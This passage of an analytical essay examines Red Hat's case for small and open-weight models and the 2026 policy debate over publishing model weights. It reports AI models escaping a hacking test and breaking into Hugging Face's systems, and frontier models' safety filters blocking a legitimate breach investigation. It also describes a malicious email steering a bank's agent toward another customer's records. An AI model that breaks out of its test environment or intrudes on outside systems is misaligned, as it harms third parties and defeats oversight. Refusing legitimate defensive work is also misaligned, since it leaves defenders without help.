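2. detection of hallucinations, the false statements that models invent
3. safety management
4. planning

The order makes sense because people can easily check whether a search found the right document, while a bad plan can spoil everything the agents do afterwards. The replacements were IBM's Granite and two of Nvidia's Nemotron models, Nano and the larger Super.

"Of course, this was more efficient but our results actually got better," Hicks said in his keynote, as Fierce Network reported. He said a company that owns both the model and the infrastructure can optimise them for its own work in ways the maker of a general-purpose model could never anticipate. This is plausible for a narrow job such as spotting hallucinations. But neither the keynote reports nor his interview in CRN's *Red Hat CEO Matt Hicks* (2026) includes scores from before and after the change. The system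 had also grown almost twentyfold, with contributions from every part of the company, which could have improved the results whichever models it used.

The 85 percent figure also doesn't measure how much Red Hat saved. Suppose the calls still going to frontier models are long pieces of reasoning, each costing 20 times as much as a call that moved. The 15 percent that stayed would then have made up 78 percent of the original bill, and Red Hat could have saved at most 22 percent. If every call had cost the same, it could have saved up to 85 percent. Hicks's estimate of 70 to 80 percent is about spending, so a count of calls can't confirm it.

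Another Red Hat employee wrote that the company's inference team had put 300 million tokens through open-weight models in two days, and that the models were good enough for reviewing code, writing first drafts of programs and investigating specific problems. This is useful evidence about the kinds of work the models can do, but the employee didn't compare them with a frontier model on the same jobs.

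### The gap in late 2026

Outside measurements show that the best open-weight models are close behind the frontier. For each leading open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the first day that a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, while the current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, which matters to organisations that won't use Chinese models. Ergo is also some evidence against Hicks's doubt, expressed in December 2025, about whether the companies spending billions on the largest models could afford to keep publishing them.

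The size of the gap depends on the test. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between January and May 2026, but its *Open-weight models* lists gaps of 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities and about 7 months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so the gap on private benchmarks is probably the better guide to performance on unfamiliar work.

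Open models do especially well at coding. In an August 2026 test by Ruby on Rails (2026), a project that maintains software for building websites, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs and the open-weight Kimi K3 in 57. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, as capable of many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Developers have responded quickly. Gillin reports that open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 56 percent in August 2026 on a gateway run by the company Vercel, which passes requests to many different models. Their share of spending was probably lower, since their tokens are usually cheaper.

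These results support Hicks's case for open models more than his case for small ones. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, far too many for a laptop or an ordinary server. A model a hundred times smaller would have 28 billion. Mozilla's September figures are more relevant to models that ordinary companies can run. On a general index of ability, the best model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on a single GPU scored 23 points below. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from a year earlier or less. If that is still true, Hicks's advice is safest for jobs that a frontier model could already do well a year ago.

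### Work that still needs a frontier model

Frontier developers keep expanding the range of jobs AI can do. The newsletter Interconnects argues that open models make a task much cheaper once they can do it, but "the best closed models keep unlocking even more valuable tasks". A company could move every routine job to a small model and still spend more on frontier models each year, because it keeps finding harder work for them.

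The Remote Labor Index shows how fast this can happen. It tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, video animation and data analysis, which represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. An agent attempts each project from start to finish, and human judges decide whether a paying client would find the result at least as good as a professional's, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025 and 16.1 percent in July 2026, *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reports. In November, Anthropic announced a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

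At that pace, a few months make a large difference. If open-weight models trailed by four months on this index, as Epoch AI found they did on its general one, the best open-weight model in November would have completed about 16 percent of the projects, compared with 41 percent for the leading model. Small models would presumably have completed fewer. But most of these projects are quite unlike the document processing Hicks has in mind. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) also cautions that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

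The difference is smaller on office work. Mozilla reports that Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on GDPval-AA, which rates models on professional tasks using chess's Elo system. That lead means winning about 63 percent of direct comparisons. Many businesses would accept the weaker answer at a lower price for an internal summary but pay for the better one in a contract negotiation. The gap is clearer on long documents. When models had to find several facts in a text of a million tokens, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41 percent.

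Hicks accepts much of this. In his outlook for 2026 on Red Hat's site, he described small models working "in conjunction with other powerful models" and listed frontier services among the things customers might build into their applications. In May he told CRN that he usually tells customers, "You will have to use frontier models". He said that a company that tries to make a model with 3 billion weights reason like Claude Opus will fail, and that one that uses Opus for high volumes will be held back by the cost. He advises getting the job working on a frontier model, then trying Granite or Nemotron Nano on each part of it, and moving up to Nemotron Super or Google's Gemma where the smaller model falls short.

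## Whether open weights make AI safer

In July 2026 the narrow gap between open-weight and frontier models became a political problem. The Chinese model Kimi K3 had alarmed Silicon Valley by coming close to American frontier performance, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and the press soon reported a renewed push inside the Trump administration to ban Chinese models. Wright responded in an August essay for Red Hat that regulators were arguing over who should hold the models and neglecting how to secure the systems people build with them.

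### Wright's case

Wright points out that an agent is a stack of software with a model inside it. The harness passes instructions to the model and carries out the actions it requests. The sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach, and guardrails filter what goes in and out. Suppose a bank has an agent that answers customers' emails, and a malicious email tricks the model into requesting another customer's records. The harness can block the request, and a good sandbox keeps those records out of the agent's reach. Wright counts three of the four main components as ordinary software engineering, so he regards AI security as mainly a software problem. The count is a poor measure of risk, because the skill that makes an agent dangerous comes from the model, but the design advice is sound.

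His second argument is that security teams can't choose which tools attackers use, so they need capable models that they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. Without such models, he writes, they risk becoming blind to the methods used against them.

He also warns that a handful of closed providers would concentrate risk, because everyone who depends on a provider suffers when it fails. He doesn't mention an example from two months earlier, which *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two of its closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Mythos line is known for finding security flaws. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide,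 whereas a security team with downloaded weights would have kept working.

Sceptics of Linux once said that only closed development could produce software reliable enough for large companies. Wright calls the doubts about open models "an exact echo" of that claim.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Red Hat also signed "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", an open letter dated 24 July that asks Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. IBM was among the 25 signatories on the copy that NVIDIA published that day, and Red Hat joined later. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

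The signatories concede that "once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose prohibition, because defenders need models comparable to the attackers' and because closed models can also fail, in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a company post on 27 July that open-weight models may carry a higher risk than closed ones because it is very hard to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". If a danger emerges later, the developer can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

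Wright's comparison with Linux doesn't answer this. When someone finds a flaw in Linux, the maintainers publish a patch, and users install it to protect their own machines. An attacker who wants a model's help has the opposite incentive, because the danger falls on other people, and so ignores the safer version and keeps the old file. That file stays in circulation for as long as anyone wants it.

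The protective software has a similar limit, because whoever runs the model decides whether to use it. Harnesses, sandboxes and guardrails can protect a bank from its own agent, but not from a criminal who runs the same weights without them. Wright explains well how a company should secure its agents, but he says much less about whether a developer should publish a model that would be very useful to criminals.

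His appeal to transparency also needs qualifying, because nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads source code. But researchers can modify an open model and study it more freely than a closed one. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

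Amodei also disputes the letter's assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the reverse is at least as likely, and worries most about biology. He argues that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while protecting a population takes years even in the best case. Wright's essay is about cybersecurity and doesn't address this argument.

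Amodei and Wright disagree less about bans than the publicity suggested. Amodei says that Anthropic has never sought a ban on open weights, and that barring American businesses from using them wouldn't prevent misuse, because the people he fears are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with weaker ones exempt. Wright's essay doesn't address such tests. They would matter most when a model failed one, because its developer might then have to keep the weights private, but the letter doesn't explain what should happen in that case.

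The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) finds Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible but doubts that restrictions would achieve much. It expects sophisticated attackers to obtain advanced capabilities anyway, and large AI companies to benefit from the restrictions. This is a fair objection to a ban but a weaker one to testing, which could still delay less skilled people from obtaining a dangerous capability.

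### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, as reported in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

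Hugging Face used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial frontier models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days and sent no stolen credentials outside the company, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

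Wright took this as a clear example of his argument, writing that proprietary models had caused the trouble and open-weight models had driven "the actual mitigations and protections". His claim about open-weight models is too strong. Hugging Face credits GLM 5.2 with the forensic analysis, but the company contained the damage by fixing its own software, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials. Those repairs are better evidence for Wright's other claim, that security is largely a matter of ordinary software.

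Other people drew different lessons:

- OpenAI argued that models with advanced hacking skills could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).
- Delangue said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", as quoted in *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.
- Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, cited the breach when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems, which no developer could do to copies of weights on other people's machines.

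Hugging Face was more careful than many who cited it. It advised companies to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an attack, but said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access. Such programmes could prevent blocked requests for organisations that enrol in time, but those organisations would still have to send sensitive data to an outside provider.

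The incident therefore shows that a closed model can cause serious harm and that an open one can be the best tool available in an emergency. It doesn't show how often criminals use open weights, because the attacker was a closed model in its developer's own test. It also doesn't show that developers should publish every stronger model, because GLM 5.2 was already available and was good enough.

### Sharing reports of failures

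On 27 July the chipmaker Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, with Red Hat as an inaugural member, to build open security tools for AI. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* calls open models "defensive assets, not liabilities", but accepts that people can misuse them and says the world needs closed models as well. Red Hat's practice fits this view. Wright wrote in a Red Hat post about the alliance that the company also belongs to OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which gives its developers AI tools for defence.

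Red Hat then helped Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and others draft the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Companies usually investigate AI failures privately, so others can't learn from them. The drafters modeled SAFE on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), and intend it to cover open and closed systems equally.

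A member would have to report an agent that enters another organisation's systems without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authority to. Some near misses would count too. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the proposed timetable:

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
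| As soon as possible | Notifies the organisations affected |
| 4 business days | Sends SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Reports on repairs |

Members would have to report even if they believed their agent was in a simulation, so the rule would clearly cover a case like OpenAI's. They would also preserve the agent's prompts and actions, much as a flight recorder does with flight data.

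This is the most practical part of Red Hat's response, and it works well for accidents. But criminals who run downloaded weights won't file reports, and they control the software that would do the recording. Even honest companies have a reason to hesitate, because the draft doesn't legally protect those that disclose damaging details. By contrast, pilots who report their own mistakes to NASA's system get some protection from penalties.

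### Business models and positions

According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Nvidia sells chips, so it can gain business when people run more models, and Red Hat is in a similar position with its inference software. None of the letter's first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

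OpenAI and Google are exceptions to this pattern. Both mainly offer closed models, but they signed within days, and OpenAI had been warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open weights earlier the same week. Signing commits a company to very little, though, and StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* noted that neither company was in the alliance when it launched.

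David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Amodei concedes that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but says this has never been his goal. Both sides' motives are reasons to check their claims carefully, but they don't affect whether anyone can recall published weights, which both agree is impossible.

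### Hicks on publishing flaws

Hicks discussed a related problem in an August 2026 interview with CRN. Open source developers used to describe security flaws openly once they found them. Many people could help fix a flaw, but often few could turn its description into a working attack. AI is good at finding flaws and building attacks, and Hicks said that issues nobody could really exploit five years ago are "now trivially exploitable".

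Hicks said Red Hat therefore now aims to "get patches out first and find smaller trusted circles". Developers already did this for the worst flaws, and he said it is becoming the default. He still expects every fix to go upstream because he sees no other way for open source to last.

Lightwell, a joint project of Red Hat and IBM, puts this into practice. Red Hat has long adapted fixes to old versions of its own products, and Lightwell extends that service to open source software in general. Wright wrote in *Securing the enterprise software fabric* that the project has $5 billion and more than 20,000 engineers. It starts with Java packages and is due to add other languages. Members of its clearing house share newly found flaws and receive patches before public disclosure. Red Hat submits every fix to the original project.

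Within weeks of becoming available, Lightwell had issued more than 7,500 patches, and its users included Bank of America and Goldman Sachs. Hicks said access to the patch network costs slightly under $1 million per account and the clearing house costs $5 million. He set the prices so that even a customer who was the best in the world at AI couldn't do the work for less. Because AI is much better at finding flaws than at fixing them, Lightwell's engineers build an attack for each flaw and check that the patch stops the attack.

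Customers may struggle to absorb the results. Hicks imagined a catalogue of 10,000 packages growing by 10,000 a week while the existing ones kept changing. In four weeks, the catalogue would reach 50,000 packages, the number he estimates Red Hat and IBM cover together.

A small hospital outside the trusted circle may use the same free library as Goldman Sachs, but it doesn't get the early patch and may not know that it needs one. A clearing house that holds unpublished flaws and working attacks also concentrates risk, much as Wright says closed AI providers do.

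Hicks maintains that closed software has just as many problems, but customers can't see them. "Do you not think every other vendor and software has the same issues?" he asked. Closed code probably hasn't escaped these problems, because AI can scan it too. But Hicks gave no comparison of flaw rates, and one would be hard to produce when customers can't see the flaws in closed software. He predicts "a great outcome for open source" because exposure forces developers to improve their habits.

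Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the security company Chainguard, is less confident in the present arrangements. He calls Mythos "a different category of threat" because it can combine several flaws into one serious attack. A model can find hundreds of flaws overnight in little-known projects, many of which depend on a few volunteers. He wrote that "the existing system is not going to keep up". According to Tech Newsday's *Chainguard joins push to protect open-source software from AI-powered vulnerability hunting* (2026), he wants one trusted organisation to vet reports and route patches, because maintainers can't cope with many groups sending them separately.

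If that fails, Lorenc wants a "maintainer of last resort" to fork abandoned projects and take them over. Wright considers private forks expensive and hard to get out of, and Lightwell promises to send every fix upstream to avoid them. Lorenc has a product to sell too, and Chainguard has committed $50 million and 100 engineers to the problem. But Lightwell's far larger budget doesn't remove the weakness he identifies, which is that an abandoned project has nobody upstream to accept the fix.

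### Caution about flaws, confidence about weights

Hicks wants to withhold details of a flaw until defenders have a patch, because AI has made those details so useful to attackers. Wright, however, wants developers to be free to publish the models that can help attackers use them. Wright also promotes early patches for Lightwell's members, so the tension exists within his own position as well as between the two men.

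The two views are consistent. A description of a flaw has few uses besides repair and attack, and it can be published once people have installed the patch. Weights have many ordinary uses, so withholding them deprives people of far more, and no later patch makes them harmless to release. If attackers already have equally good tools, withholding weights mainly hurts defenders.

That last condition isn't met when a model is the first of its kind that anyone can download. Hicks's rule would then suggest giving defenders the model first, letting them find and fix what vulnerabilities they can, and publishing the weights later. The Decoder reported that the UK AI Security Institute found open-weight models trail the frontier by a few months on cybersecurity, so something like this already happens by accident, with defenders who have access to the best closed models getting a head start.

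A few months may not be enough. Wright wrote in June that developers had patched fewer than 1 percent of the flaws that AI had discovered. If so, defenders need repairs more than they need tools for finding flaws. Releasing another powerful model to everyone could help attackers before it helps defenders, since attackers need only one unpatched flaw. Wright's figure is one of the better arguments for delaying the release of unusually capable weights.

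Hicks came close to addressing the subject in August, when he said that open-weight models had become powerful and that "keeping that genie in the bottle" was critically important. He had just been discussing OpenShell, Nvidia's software for isolating agents, so he probably meant containing agents rather than withholding weights. Companies can contain the agents they run themselves, but neither Hicks nor Wright has explained how to contain a published model that someone else runs.

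### US policy at the end of 2026

At the end of 2026 the United States had no general ban on open weights and did not require a licence to publish them. On 4 August the White House showed AI companies a framework for reviewing new frontier models. According to Xinhua, the framework invites developers of closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities to submit them for testing before release, and exempts American open-weight models. The exemption may not be permanent, since officials could review an open model later if its abilities jumped. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

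Exempting open models as a category from pre-release testing is hard to justify on safety grounds alone. If a danger emerges after release, a developer can withdraw a closed model but not an open one, so testing beforehand matters more for open models. It would make sense to exempt weaker models instead.

U.S. officials considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese model developers, but backed off after objections from Silicon Valley, The Decoder reported, citing the New York Times. Officials accuse the developers of large-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, but by mid-October the government had not blacklisted them for it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower measures, including limits on government purchases and support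 for American open models.

A broader restriction would face legal and practical obstacles. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, which the US constitution protects. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. In November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) were still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether a government could implement one.
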